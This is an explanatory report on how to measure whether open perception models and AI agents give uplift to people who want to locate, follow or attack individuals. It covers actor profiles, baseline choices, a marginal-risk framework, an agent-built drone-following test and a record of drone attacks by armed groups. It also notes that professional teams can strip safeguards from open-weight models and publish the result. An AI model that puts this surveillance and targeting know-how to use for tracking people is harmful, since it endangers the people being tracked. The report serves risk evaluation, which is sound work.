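# Measuring whether open perception models make it easier to track and target individuals

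## What perception models do and what uplift means

A perception model turns data from a camera or another sensor into information, such as where the people in a picture are or where the camera itself is. Cars, phones, farm machines, drones and security systems run these models, and anyone can download many of the good ones. AI agents, which are language models that write and run code or use tools over many steps, can now help combine several perception models into a working system. The abilities used to find a lost walker could also help someone find, follow and hurt a particular person. Evaluators use the word "uplift" to mean how much more a given person can achieve with a model than without it.

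### The perception tasks

In June 2026, two hikers did not return from a walking track in Australia's Snowy Mountains. The state fire service launched a drone as it got dark. The drone's software detected the pair in the bush, a thermal camera zoomed in to confirm the detection, and the operator used a spotlight to guide a ground crew to them (Fire and Rescue NSW, 2026). A search like this could use any of seven perception tasks.

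| Task | Takes in | Gives out | In a search for a hiker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | One image | A box around each person or object, with a confidence score | A spot on the hillside that is probably a person |
| Segmentation | An image, often with a word, a click or an example | The exact pixels that belong to each object | The outline of a red jacket against the scrub |
| Tracking | A video | The same label on the same person from frame to frame | One walker, kept apart from the others on the path |
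| Re-identification | A picture of a person and a collection of other pictures | The collection, ranked by likeness | Earlier footage that may show the same walker |
| Face recognition | A picture of a face and one or more known faces | A match score, and a name if the known faces carry names | Confirmation that this is the missing person |
| Visual localisation | The current view, plus a map or earlier pictures with known positions | Where the camera is and which way it points | The drone's own position |
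| Navigation | A position, a map and a destination | A route and the movements that follow it | The next leg of the search |

A detector's output is a list of candidates, and somebody usually has to check them. When rescuers searched the Italian Alps for a hiker who had been missing for almost a year, an AI system marked "suspicious spots" in drone photographs, one of which led them to his body, according to NDTV's *Hiker Missing For Nearly A Year Found After AI Spots His Helmet*. Misses are harder to notice than false alarms, because an image with no detections looks the same whether nobody is there or the detector has missed someone. In a test on 300 real night-time drone images, reported in *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026), the detector found 2 of 759 people.

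Tracking is a separate task from detection because a detector must treat all people alike, while a tracker must tell them apart. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from Meta that does both with separate parts. On each new frame, the detector finds everything that fits the request, and the tracker predicts where each outline from the previous frame has moved. The model then matches detections to predictions by how much their outlines overlap, and treats any unmatched detection as a new object.

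Re-identification is used to find the hiker again after they walk out of one camera's view and into another's. *Person Re-ID in 2025* (Balasubramanian, 2026) describes the usual method. A model is trained to convert each cropped picture of a person into a list of numbers, so that pictures of the same person get similar numbers and pictures of different people get different ones. It then ranks the collection by how close each picture's numbers are to those of the picture in question. The method assumes that a detector has already made the crops, and its accuracy often falls badly in places unlike the training footage. It also always ranks some picture first, even when the hiker appears nowhere in the collection. *REMIND* (2026), a paper on indoor navigation, notes that re-identification is also limited because it looks up the closest match without building a memory of the individual over successive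 sightings.

Re-identification can match a person by clothing and build when the face isn't visible, but it may fail if the person changes jacket. Face recognition still works after a change of clothes and can supply a name, provided the camera gets a clear enough view of the face and the name is on file. Visual localisation and navigation concern the camera's own movement, and they matter most indoors, where satellite positioning is poor.

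### Open weights and general use

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine its output for a given input. When a developer publishes them, the model has open weights, and anyone can run or alter it on their own computer, outside the developer's view. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes this from open source, since developers often withhold the training code and data and may attach licence conditions. It also stresses that release is irreversible. A hosting site can take a file down, which stops casual users, but copies remain on other people's machines. Developers may require little before a download. Meta, for example, asks visitors to the *SAM 3.1* download page to share their contact details and accept conditions.

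Older segmentation models worked from a fixed list of labels, but the SAM 3 family accepts any short noun phrase or an example image. Meta's *SAM 3.1* (2026) lists uses as varied as monitoring wildlife in camera-trap videos, underwater research, video effects on Instagram, and showing shoppers how a lamp would look in their room. One ready-made template blurs faces and number plates. Where the model does badly, as with specialist medical terms, users can retrain it on a small set of labelled pictures.

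These models are general in the sense that neither the input, which is pixels and sometimes a phrase, nor the output, which is a set of outlines, includes the user's purpose. With the same weights, a farmer can count sheep, a football club can follow its players, a police force can search street footage, and a stalker can watch a doorway. The safety report warns that users can remove safeguards from open-weight models more easily than from closed ones. A plain detector usually has no such safeguards to remove, because it receives no information about how its boxes will be used.

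Researchers call this dual use. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, adopt a broad definition in which a technology has a good or at least harmless main purpose and a potentially harmful second use that its developers did not intend. *Robust Onion* (2026), a study of how detectors cope with poor images, acknowledges that more robust models help with disaster response and wildlife monitoring but also lower the technical barrier to covert tracking.

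### Why the question arises now

Computer vision has had military and police customers for decades. In *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, Garcia and Katirai (2026) looked for documented military or surveillance work among sponsors of the field's three main conferences from 2004 to 2024. They excluded sponsors with no technical stake, such as publishers and universities, which left 469 companies and research institutes. They checked each sponsor's own website first, then searched the web, then six public databases. They found such work for 44 per cent of the sponsors, of which 136 had military ties and 70 had surveillance ties alone. About 30 per cent of the sponsors with ties did not disclose them. Among face-recognition companies, 83 per cent had surveillance ties, although some categories in that breakdown may contain as few as three companies.

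Two of Garcia and Katirai's cases show how hard it is to sort research into good and bad. In 2020 AnyVision, an Israeli surveillance company, paid for the prizes in a competition to make face recognition less biased by gender and skin colour. Garcia and Katirai point out that a company that monitors Arab communities has its own reasons for wanting software that works equally well on darker faces. NATO funded research on finding buried landmines, which protects civilians but could also help an army advance.

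The 44 per cent figure should be read with caution because it includes both a conglomerate with one defence contract and a missile manufacturer. Garcia and Katirai also say that their data show correlation and that they cannot trace a particular weapon to a particular sponsorship. They define surveillance as inherently harmful, whereas *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) treats it as sometimes useful for safety and humanitarian work. Even so, the sponsorship data make it hard to describe harmful uses as rare accidents at the margins of the field. A larger study by Kalluri and colleagues similarly found that more than 19,000 papers and 23,000 patents in computer vision focused mostly on detecting humans, according to Nature Asia (2025).

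None of this concerns what a lone attacker or an armed group can do with a downloaded model. Righetti and Boulanin come closer to that question. They argue that open publications, software and hardware in robotics lower barriers for states and non-state actors alike, and that newer models lower them further because a generalist model that works across many robots and sensors needs less engineering before somebody can misuse it. They call such models increasingly "misuse-ready". They also concede that even experts can fail to use badly documented code, and they think closing research indiscriminately would do great damage. As evidence, they give examples of armies and armed groups that adopted open civilian tools. An evaluator also needs to know what those groups would have managed with a commercial product or an older tool, which the examples don't show.

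### The model and the agent that connects it

Turning open-weight perception models into a working system takes engineering. The models expect different inputs, run at different speeds and fail in different ways, so a person has to choose them, adapt them and make them work together. A user can therefore get help both from the perception models, which supply skills such as finding people in video, and from an AI agent, which can do some of the engineering.

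Anthropic's *Project Pilot*, a set of tests from July 2026, illustrates the division. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, worked with Andon Labs, which created the benchmark and ran the tests. The task was to use a small drone to find and follow a designated person in an office. Andon Labs split it into five parts: build a map from video, locate the drone on the map, fly between rooms, detect the person from a reference photograph, and follow them. Anthropic says that known algorithms exist for each part, and that the difficulty lies in recognising the problems, finding existing tools, adapting them and chaining them together. This is its engineers' judgement, and Anthropic sells agents that do this sort of work, but the judgement fits the experience of most people who have tried to assemble software from parts.

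The agents wrote the program that flew the drone, and their work was finished before take-off. Andon Labs' *Should we be worried about how good AI is getting at coding* explains that single commands such as "go forward 3m" made the drone too slow to follow anyone, and that the models were very bad at giving them. The boundary between the agent's work and the software's is less clear in other systems. Meta describes a language model that uses SAM 3 as a tool, proposing a phrase, inspecting the outlines that come back and trying again until they fit.

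The distinction matters because the two kinds of help reach different people. A computer-vision engineer gains from a better detector but may gain little from an agent, since the engineer could have written the connecting code anyway. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* similarly suggests that a skilled surveillance engineer may be less likely to get stuck without a language model's help. A novice may be unable to use the weights alone, but an agent might turn them into a working system. An evaluator who tests only the detector would miss this effect, and one who tests only the finished system could credit the detector with work the agent did.

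The means of control differ too. A company that hosts an agent on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. It can do none of this with downloaded weights, and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls the misuse risk from releasing dangerous models openly "persistent and irreversible". Agents now come in open-weight form as well. Semafor reported in August 2026 that, in AISI's tests, the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability. The lag could be shorter or longer for writing drone or camera software, but a hosted agent's refusal may still delay a determined user by only months.

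### Uplift and capability

Capability is what a model can do in a test. Uplift is a change in what somebody achieves:

*uplift = outcome with the model − outcome without it*

Uplift compares an outcome for the same actor doing the same task with and without the model. The outcome might be the chance of success, the time the task takes or its cost. "Without the model" means with whatever tools and help the actor already has, and the choice of this baseline can change the result a great deal.

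A more capable model can provide less uplift, as an invented example of two rescue teams shows. The first team has a thermal camera and an experienced crew, and it finds 90 of every 100 lost hikers. With an excellent detector, which picks out 95 of 100 people in a standard set of test images, it finds 92. The second team watches ordinary video on a laptop and finds 20 of every 100 hikers. With a mediocre detector, which picks out 60 of 100 people in the same images, it finds 50. The uplift is 2 percentage points for the first team and 30 for the second. The first team gains little because it could already do nearly everything its detector does, and the hikers it still misses lie under rock or thick forest where no camera can see them. The second team would have gained even more from the better detector. Uplift therefore depends on the user and the task as well as the model, so no model has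 a single uplift figure.

Published definitions of uplift vary. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that the research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance as uplift, that the UK institute means help to bad actors with harmful tasks, and that OpenAI, which rarely uses the word, means changes between versions of a model. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls the concept "not well defined" and argues that the definition should be based on an explicit account of who might do what harm.

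Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, also compare success with a model to success with conventional tools, but they divide the two rates instead of subtracting them as in the formula above. For the two rescue teams the ratios are about 1.02 and 2.5, so the same team gains more by either measure. When success is rare, a large ratio can correspond to a small difference. If a model raises an attacker's chance from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000, the ratio is 5, which Vaccaro and colleagues suggest as the smallest effect a safety study should be designed to catch. The difference is 0.4 of a percentage point, or four extra successes in 1,000 attempts. When the starting chance is zero, the ratio becomes infinite, which they treat as a warning that the model has made a new kind of actor dangerous. The difference is better for estimating how much additional harm to expect.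 Readers can calculate both measures if a study publishes both success rates.

A benchmark score doesn't measure what someone could already do without the model. Meta reports that SAM 3 doubled the score of earlier systems on Meta's own test of finding whatever a phrase names. But Meta also says that existing models could already handle common concepts such as "person" and struggled with phrases like "the striped red umbrella". SAM 3 therefore helps someone who only needs to find people much less than the doubled score suggests, though it may be more help in picking out one person by their clothes.

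Success stories also don't show what would have happened without the software. The hikers in the Snowy Mountains were waving a red phone light at a drone with a thermal camera, so a good operator might well have found them without it. Similarly, an attacker who used AI might have been able to carry out the same attack without it.

Trials in biology have measured how much language models help novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks in a laboratory, about half of them with access to language models that beat experts on biology benchmarks. Four people with the models (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, against five with only the internet (6.6 per cent). Those numbers are too small to rule out a modest benefit, and the group with models tended to get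 further through the steps. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a larger effect on biology tasks done at a computer, where language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. Searching recorded video for a face is also done at a computer, but getting a machine to follow a moving person through a real building is more like laboratory work, so a large gain on the first would be weak evidence of a gain on the second.

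## Choosing the actor, the harm and the comparison

Uplift depends on the user and the task, so an evaluator has to decide three things before running a test: who the attacker is, what they want to do to the victim, and what they would use if the model did not exist. An evaluator who leaves one of these vague can define it after seeing the results and make the same model look harmless or alarming.

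### The actor

A claim that a novice could do something means little unless the novice is described. Zhang (2026) collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve AI companies' safety policies, covering cyberattacks and biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. Magic described a talented computer-science undergraduate with three months and $1 million to spend on computing. Microsoft referred to a "low-skilled actor", and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia did not describe an attacker. Zhang argues that companies with different attackers in mind are measuring the difference a model makes against different baselines.

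Zhang's remedy is to rate the attacker on six attributes: technical skill with AI, knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, equipment, money and time. Each attribute has four or five tiers. The money tiers run from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and the time tiers from under a day to over six months. Past cases give some idea of which tiers real attackers fall into. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. Among 272 American terrorism cases with usable dates, a quarter took 20 days or less to plan and half took 95 days or less.

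Zhang designed the taxonomy for weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, so it needs some adapting for attacks on individuals. It omits what the attacker already knows about the victim, such as their face, friends and routine, and how serious a mistake would be for the attacker. The table below adds both to a condensed version of Zhang's attributes. Its entries are assumptions for planning a test, and an evaluator with better local evidence should replace them.

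| Actor | Skill and organisation | Money and time | Knowledge of the victim | Tolerance of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive ex-partner | Works alone with consumer apps | Under $1,000; may persist for years | Extensive, unless the victim has moved and cut contact | Moderate: can retry a search, but fears discovery |
| Lone attacker | Works alone; skill varies from none to professional | Usually under $50,000; days to months | Often only public information | Low for a particular victim, high if anyone in a crowd will do |
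| Organised armed group | Dozens of members or more, including some specialists | $50,000 to several million; months or years | Public information and informants | Often high |
| State agency | Hundreds of staff, including experts | Over $10 million; years | Official records and intelligence | Usually low, since mistakes have legal and political costs |

These profiles call for different tests. An ex-partner often knows where the victim lives, so testing whether a model helps locate people matters mainly for victims who have fled. A state agency can write or buy its own software, so a free model may save it money without changing whom it can track or target. An ex-partner may also keep trying for months. Zhang warns that participants need time to get used to an unfamiliar set-up, so a two-hour test could badly underestimate what such a person could do.

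Attackers can be hard to rate, even with defined tiers. One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised microbiologist with "minimal experience" of AI beyond consumer interfaces. Zhang puts this person in the tier for people who run their own models, which is one tier higher than the definitions imply. It would be sensible for two people to rate each profile separately and settle any differences before the test.

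Less skilled attackers can also use the work of more skilled ones. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) divide the users of open-weight models into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to those of the model developer's own team. They note that a professional team can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the result, after which ordinary users only have to download it. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, and Z.AI, which develops open-weight models and so has an interest in how others judge them.

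Engineering work can spread in the same way. If somebody publishes a finished program that combines several perception models, the ex-partner no longer needs the skill to build one. An evaluator should check which finished tools exist at the time of the test, and check again later. Because an open release reaches every kind of user at once, it is better to answer the question separately for several actors than to average over them.

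### The harm

Locating someone means learning where they are, or where they will be at a known time. The attacker needs to succeed only once, can check a list of candidates by hand and can do much of the work at a computer. A test should record whether the attacker gets the right place, how long it takes and how many wrong places come first. Wrong places also matter because somebody else may live there.

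Following someone over time could mean searching new camera footage for them every day or keeping them in view as they move, and a test has to specify which. Average accuracy is a poor measure of following, because a tracker could be right in 95 per cent of frames in a long video and still end up following a stranger. More informative measures are how long the system stays with the right person and how often it finds them again after losing them.

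A physical attack requires a weapon, an opportunity and the will to use both, and a perception model supplies none of these by itself. Nobody can ethically test the whole sequence from locating a person to attacking them, so evaluators test harmless earlier steps and use the results to estimate the risk of an attack. This can fail because a model that is much better at locating people doesn't always make an attack more likely. An ex-partner who shares custody of a child already knows where the victim will be on Friday afternoon, and anyone can look up when a politician will give a speech. But being located or followed can itself force somebody to leave a home or a job, so these are harms to measure even when no attack follows.

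### The baseline

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 researchers with experience of human uplift studies. They distinguish the control condition (what the comparison group in one study may use) from the baseline (the reference point for judging effects across studies or over time). For example, a study might give its control group today's search engines and also compare the result with what people could do in 2021.

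Both choices can change the answer. In an invented example, volunteers try to find one consenting person in a day of recorded shopping-centre footage, and 60% succeed with a new open model.

| What the comparison group uses | Successes per 100 | Apparent uplift, in percentage points | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, only their eyes | 15 | +45 | The effect of all AI perception tools together |
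| Search engines and consumer products | 40 | +20 | The gain for somebody who would otherwise use what is in the shops |
| Last year's open models | 55 | +5 | What this release adds to earlier ones |
| A hired expert with professional tools | 80 | −20 | Whether the model is as good as paid help |

The "no AI" comparison gives the largest effect but is the least realistic. Phones already sort photographs by face and doorbell cameras already detect people, so the comparison group would have to go without devices that most attackers own. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed made a similar point about programmers, who had autocomplete before they had AI assistants.

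For most individual attackers, the natural comparison is consumer products, limited to those the attacker could afford and would think of using. For an armed group that already employs a skilled pilot or engineer, that expert is a better comparison. A model that performs worse than an expert can still be harmful, because experts cost money and may refuse the job or call the police. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, has a useful test, which counts an outcome as "net new" only if the attacker described could not achieve it with existing tools at the same scale and cost. By that test, an outcome can be new for an ex-partner with $500 even if professional investigators have been able to achieve it for years.

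A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights may want to compare it with last year's open models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), an OpenAI paper on the company's gpt-oss models, used this comparison because a developer can do so little after release. The comparison models included DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model for misuse, which could make that model look more dangerous relative to the others. The same error is easy to make with perception models. If an evaluator spends a month adapting a new detector but runs the old one as downloaded, the difference in results will reflect the adaptation as well as the models themselves.

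The larger problem is that small increases add up. If each of five yearly releases adds 5 points, each comparison with the previous year will show an increase of only 5, but the last model will be 25 points above the starting point. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" scenario. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes judging each open release by the previous one as a "slippery slope", and also warns against relying on closed models as the comparison. If a company withdraws the closed model that justified an open release, the open weights will still be available.

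Comparing a model with the tools available at a fixed date keeps the baseline from drifting. For biological and chemical risks, OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, although Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising its safety framework. But a fixed baseline becomes outdated, and after enough years it no longer reflects the tools any attacker would use. It is probably best to report two figures: one against what the attacker would use today, which estimates what this model adds, and one against a fixed date, which shows how far the whole field has moved.

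### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built a six-step framework for assessing marginal risk, meaning the extra risk that open models bring compared with closed models or older technology. They applied it to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left steps incomplete. They wrote about large general-purpose models, but the steps also apply to perception models, as in the case of an abusive ex-partner who searches video for a victim who has moved away.

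1. *Identify the threat.* The evaluator names the attacker, the attacker's resources and the way in which the misuse would happen. "Stalking with AI" is too broad, since it could mean anything from searching old footage to following somebody in the street.
2. *Describe the existing risk.* Ex-partners already find people by asking mutual friends or paying an investigator. If most of those who try succeed anyway, a model has little left to add.
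3. *Describe the existing defences.* These include court orders, confidential addresses and rules on who may see camera footage. If the ex-partner can't get the footage, a better way of searching it is useless.
4. *Look for evidence of marginal risk.* This is where a test belongs. It should compare the open model with existing tools and perhaps with a closed service. A closed service can refuse only the misuse it recognises, and a stalker may upload the same photograph as a family searching for a missing relative.
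5. *Ask how easily society could defend against the new risk.* Withdrawing published weights won't work. Tighter control of footage might, as might removing programs that somebody has packaged for stalking from the sites that host them.
6. *State the uncertainties and assumptions.* The result may depend, for example, on the quality of the video, or on nobody publishing an easier program next month.

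Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases in full. They judged the marginal risk low for programs that search software for security flaws, because attackers had long had automated tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of people made without their consent, because users could adapt open models to depict a specific person, and people with no expertise could use an adapted model once somebody had shared it. They reached this second judgment even though people had been able to make such images with Photoshop for years and a Telegram bot had already produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.

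Harm to a named individual is more like the image case than the software case. The attacker is often someone the victim knows, and downloading the same model does little to protect the victim, whereas a software company can use a flaw-finder to repair its own code. This resemblance is a reason to test, but it isn't the evidence that step 4 requires. The framework also doesn't settle whether to publish a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't provide a way to weigh the risks of openness against the benefits, and that it can't cover risks nobody has thought of.

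### Whether uplift matters in this field

Some people think open models already give violent groups what they need. In *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, Fishman (2026) argues that armies hesitate to let machines choose targets because the machines make mistakes, failures waste expensive equipment, and hitting the wrong person has political and moral consequences. He argues that terrorists often care less about all three, so they can make do with modest open models that run on simple devices, especially against civilians who are not hiding. Fishman used to lead Facebook's work against terrorist and other dangerous organisations. He co-founded Cinder, which sells safety infrastructure to AI companies, and discloses a commercial interest in policies on AI misuse.

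The argument is persuasive for attacks on broad categories of people, which Fishman's examples describe, but much weaker for an attack on one named person. A system that recognises the intended victim nine times in ten and wrongly flags one stranger in a hundred would flag about ten strangers in a crowd of 1,000. A group that wants to hurt anyone in the crowd can tolerate those errors, but someone looking for a particular person can't, unless they have another way to confirm a match. Fishman offers no measurements, and his forecast that such attacks will probably come within a few years is a judgement. If he is right that modest models are good enough, a better one adds little for these groups. His argument supports a large uplift over no AI and perhaps a small one over last year's models.

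The opposite view is that uplift is the wrong concern. Building an autonomous drone takes a few hundred lines of well-documented code, so a sufficiently motivated person could have done it in 2022, whereas a biological weapon takes years of laboratory practice. A single drone also does limited harm, unlike a pathogen that spreads.

The claim about 2022 is plausible for a good engineer, but uplift is about how many people could do something, not whether it was possible. A "sufficiently motivated" person would have to be willing to learn to program, debug and test for as long as it takes. Many real plots don't last that long, as the planning times above suggest, and many people who want to hurt a former partner will never write any code. A determined person with Photoshop could fake sexual images long before open models could, but easier tools still led to far more of them.

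The harm from a single attack is bounded, which is a good reason not to treat drones like pandemics. OpenAI reserves "severe harm" for thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and an attack on one person falls far below that. But small harms can add up. If 10,000 people each tried to attack one person, and a tool raised their chance of success from 2 to 5 per cent, there would be 300 more victims. Fishman adds that terrorists choose targets for their political effect, which the number of deaths may not reflect.

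Much of the disagreement disappears once each side states which attacker it has in mind and what baseline it is using. A group that will accept almost any victim may already have what it needs. It is unclear how much a new model would help people who have a particular victim in mind but little technical skill, and neither side provides the data to settle this.

### A specimen question

For an abusive ex-partner trying to locate someone, an evaluator might ask the following.

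An evaluation could measure how many percentage points a named, fixed set of open-weight perception models and one named open-weight AI agent add to the share of novices who can find a consenting volunteer in recorded video. The participants are adults who have never written a program, and each works alone with a laptop, $500 and 20 hours spread over two weeks. Each receives three photographs of the volunteer and 50 hours of footage from ten cameras in a staged public building, where the volunteer appears 12 times in different clothes. Participants succeed if they mark at least nine of those appearances with no more than two false matches. The control group may use search engines and any consumer product within the budget except an AI agent. A second group has the same tools as the control group plus the best open perception models published by the end of 2025. A third has the new perception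 models without the agent, so that the evaluators can separate the models' effect from the agent's. The evaluators decide in advance that a gain of 10 points over the control group would change their advice. Whatever the result, they publish every group's success rate and the differences between groups, with 95 per cent confidence intervals for the differences.

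## What drone attacks by non-state actors show

Insurgents, cartels and lone attackers have used drones as weapons for about a decade. In nearly all the documented cases, a person steered the drone by watching its camera feed or set its destination before launch. These cases are the best guide to the baseline for physical attacks because they show what people outside governments can already do with consumer products and where they fail. A new perception model helps only attackers who are limited by perception. A lack of skill, trouble with explosives, a shortage of drones and police intervention seem to have stopped more attackers than perception problems have.

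### Attacks on named people

Public reports describe few attempts to kill a specific person with a drone, and most of the intended victims held office. The table lists four attacks and one foiled plot. The reporting doesn't document automated perception in any of them.

| Date | Attacker | Intended victim | Outcome | Apparent limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | People linked to Venezuelan military defectors | President Nicolás Maduro, at a parade in Caracas | Maduro survived | Control of the drones, or defences |
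| 2019 | A man in the United States | His former girlfriend | He dropped home-made bombs on her house | Probably payload and skill |
| November 2021 | Iraqi insurgents | Prime Minister Mustafa al-Kadhimi, at home in Baghdad | Al-Kadhimi survived | Reaching a person inside a building |
| Late 2024 | Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), a Syrian rebel group | The government's head of military security in Hama | HTS killed him | None apparent |
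| October 2025 | Suspected jihadists | Belgian Prime Minister Bart De Wever and other politicians | Police arrested the suspects first | Police intelligence |

The attackers in the first three cases didn't need help finding their targets. Maduro was giving a televised speech, al-Kadhimi was at his residence, and the American knew where his former girlfriend lived. *The ungoverned sky* (Paterson and Khalil, 2026), a policy brief that the Australian Federal Police helped to fund, points out that the drones in Baghdad bypassed the guards on the ground. A human pilot can fly a drone past guards without AI. Software that kept a drone pointed at the right person might have helped the attackers in Caracas, but it is hard to tell from public accounts whether the pilots lost sight of Maduro or lost control of the drones.

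HTS did kill its chosen victim, but it had unusual advantages. Dass (2026) reports in *Understanding Terrorist Innovation* that the group's drone unit spent more than ten years on research, development and training. A new perception model would probably have added little for pilots that experienced.

Attackers have also used drones to scout places before going there themselves. Paterson and Khalil report drone reconnaissance in one of the two attempts on Donald Trump's life during the 2024 campaign. Police found a small drone when they broke up a plot against the Pope in Indonesia that year. Its role was unclear, but Dass (2026), in *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism*, thinks the plotters probably meant it for surveillance. Both targets had public schedules, and a person could study the venue by watching the video, without software to interpret it.

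Some cases are impossible to classify. In July 2026 a drone fell near the home of Itamar Ben-Gvir, Israel's national security minister. It carried no explosives and hurt nobody, and the authorities were still investigating at the time of the report (Bloemhof, 2026, *Drone falls near Ben-Gvir’s home in Kiryat Arba, no explosives found*). The drone could have been sent to watch the minister, or it could have strayed there. An evaluator should list such a case as unresolved, because counting it as an attack would noticeably change a total this small.

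### Attacks on places, patrols and crowds

Armed groups use drones far more often against bases, patrols and neighbourhoods than against specific individuals. The reports on the following cases don't document any use of automated perception.

| Date and place | Attacker | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017, Iraq and Syria | Islamic State | Government and Coalition forces | Alarm and delays, but little serious damage |
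| April 2021, Michoacán, Mexico | Suspected cartel members | Police | Two officers wounded |
| January 2026, Colombia | ELN and FARC fighters | Police and military units | Seven attacks in one month |
| January 2026, Niamey, Niger | Islamic State Sahel Province | An airport and air base | At least three damaged hangars |
| March 2026, Gao, Mali | Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a separatist group | A military camp | No major damage visible in satellite images |
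| November 2026, Aden, Yemen | Houthis | A residential neighbourhood | Three people killed and seven injured |

Islamic State began using drones in 2014 to scout and film propaganda, and by 2016 it was using them in attacks. Dass attributes its progress to territory where it could experiment, a central weapons committee, specialist recruits and a supply network across several regions. Small payloads limited the damage, and American jamming stopped many flights. Pilots could see their targets on screen, so recognising them was not the main difficulty.

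There is less evidence on Mexican cartels. Armed Conflict Location & Event Data (ACLED), which records political violence around the world, includes Mexico in *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) among at least 17 countries where non-state groups operated drones that year. Peterson (2026) mentions in *From Propaganda to Practice* that cartels have tried to infiltrate the war in Ukraine to learn about drones, which suggests that they still consider human expertise worth some effort to get.

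Colombian groups mostly attack police, army patrols and each other, according to The Guardian. Drone attacks reached 41 municipalities in 2025, up from 12 the year before, so buying a drone and learning to fly it were unlikely to be serious obstacles. The increase doesn't show that the groups could pick out one person, since any officer at a police station would serve their purpose.

*AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026), the most detailed regional study, covers 245 drone incidents involving armed groups in seven African countries between September 2023 and July 2026. Fixed installations, such as bases and militia camps, were the target in 69 per cent of the incidents. To attack these, the groups needed the target's location and a pilot, but did not need software that follows a moving person.

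Training the pilots took a lot of time and equipment, however. Eighteen people flew about 25 drones in the attack at Gao, which news reports called a swarm, though that word often means drones that coordinate themselves. Lyammouri and Milnes estimate that the FLA needed roughly 8,600 hours of training, 180 practice drones, and some 54 people to support the pilots. They derived these figures from Ukrainian training data, adjusted for conditions in the Sahel, so the true numbers could be quite different. If the estimates are roughly right, software that made drones easier to fly could help such a group substantially, even if it could not recognise anyone.

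Lyammouri and Milnes nevertheless judge that a lack of drones holds these groups back more than a lack of ability. The groups have demonstrated advanced tactics but don't use any of them on a large scale. JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate that carries out the most drone strikes in the region, has shown no new capability for over a year and prefers methods that let it reuse drones. Footage that the FLA released after the attack on Kidal in April 2026 showed only four strike runs, which Lyammouri and Milnes attribute to too few operators, limited supplies and unreliable equipment. Better perception would ease the shortage of operators and might save some of the drones that trainees crash, but the groups would still need a supplier.

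State-backed groups face fewer such limits. The Houthis, who attacked Aden, have had technical help from Iran for years. Xinhua's *Airstrikes, Houthi drone attack kill 5, injure 18 across Yemen* (2026) attributes the casualty figures for Aden to a security official, and it is unclear what the Houthis meant to hit. In Sudan, both the army and the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group fighting it, get drones through foreign networks. Drone strikes there killed more than 1,630 civilians between January and October 2026, according to UN figures in Bernacchi (2026), *Drone Strikes Killed More Than 1,630 Civilians in Sudan*. That total covers the whole war, so it doesn't measure what a group can do without state support.

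In August 2026, a drone with explosives and a detonator was also found at a German airport that Ukrainian aircraft use (Zimmermann, 2026, *Explosive drone found at German airport used by Ukrainian aircraft*). Whoever was responsible, the drone endangered the airport and anyone who happened to be there.

### Foiled plots

Outside war zones, most of the evidence comes from plots that police stopped. On 1 May 2026 a court in Phoenix, Arizona, sentenced a man over an Islamic State-inspired plan to attack the city's Pride celebrations. He intended to bomb a building and then use what he called a "bomb drone" on the fleeing crowd. Peterson notes that the kind of drone he meant is still unclear, so that part of the plan may not have been far advanced.

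The FBI arrested him on 18 October 2024, just before the festival, when he was 17 (ABC15's *Man pleads guilty to terroristic threats toward Phoenix Pride celebration in 2024*). Investigators found that he had chatted online about terrorist groups and had bomb-making supplies shipped to him. The indictment mentioned two co-conspirators (SAN's *Arizona teen charged with terrorism in connection with Pride parade plot*), although Peterson uses the case as an example of the threat from lone actors. He was sentenced to nearly two years, with credit for time served, followed by probation (FOX 10 Phoenix's *Prison time for Phoenix Pride threat suspect*). He planned to attack a crowd, which doesn't require recognizing any individual, and he was arrested before anyone could learn whether he had the skill to do it.

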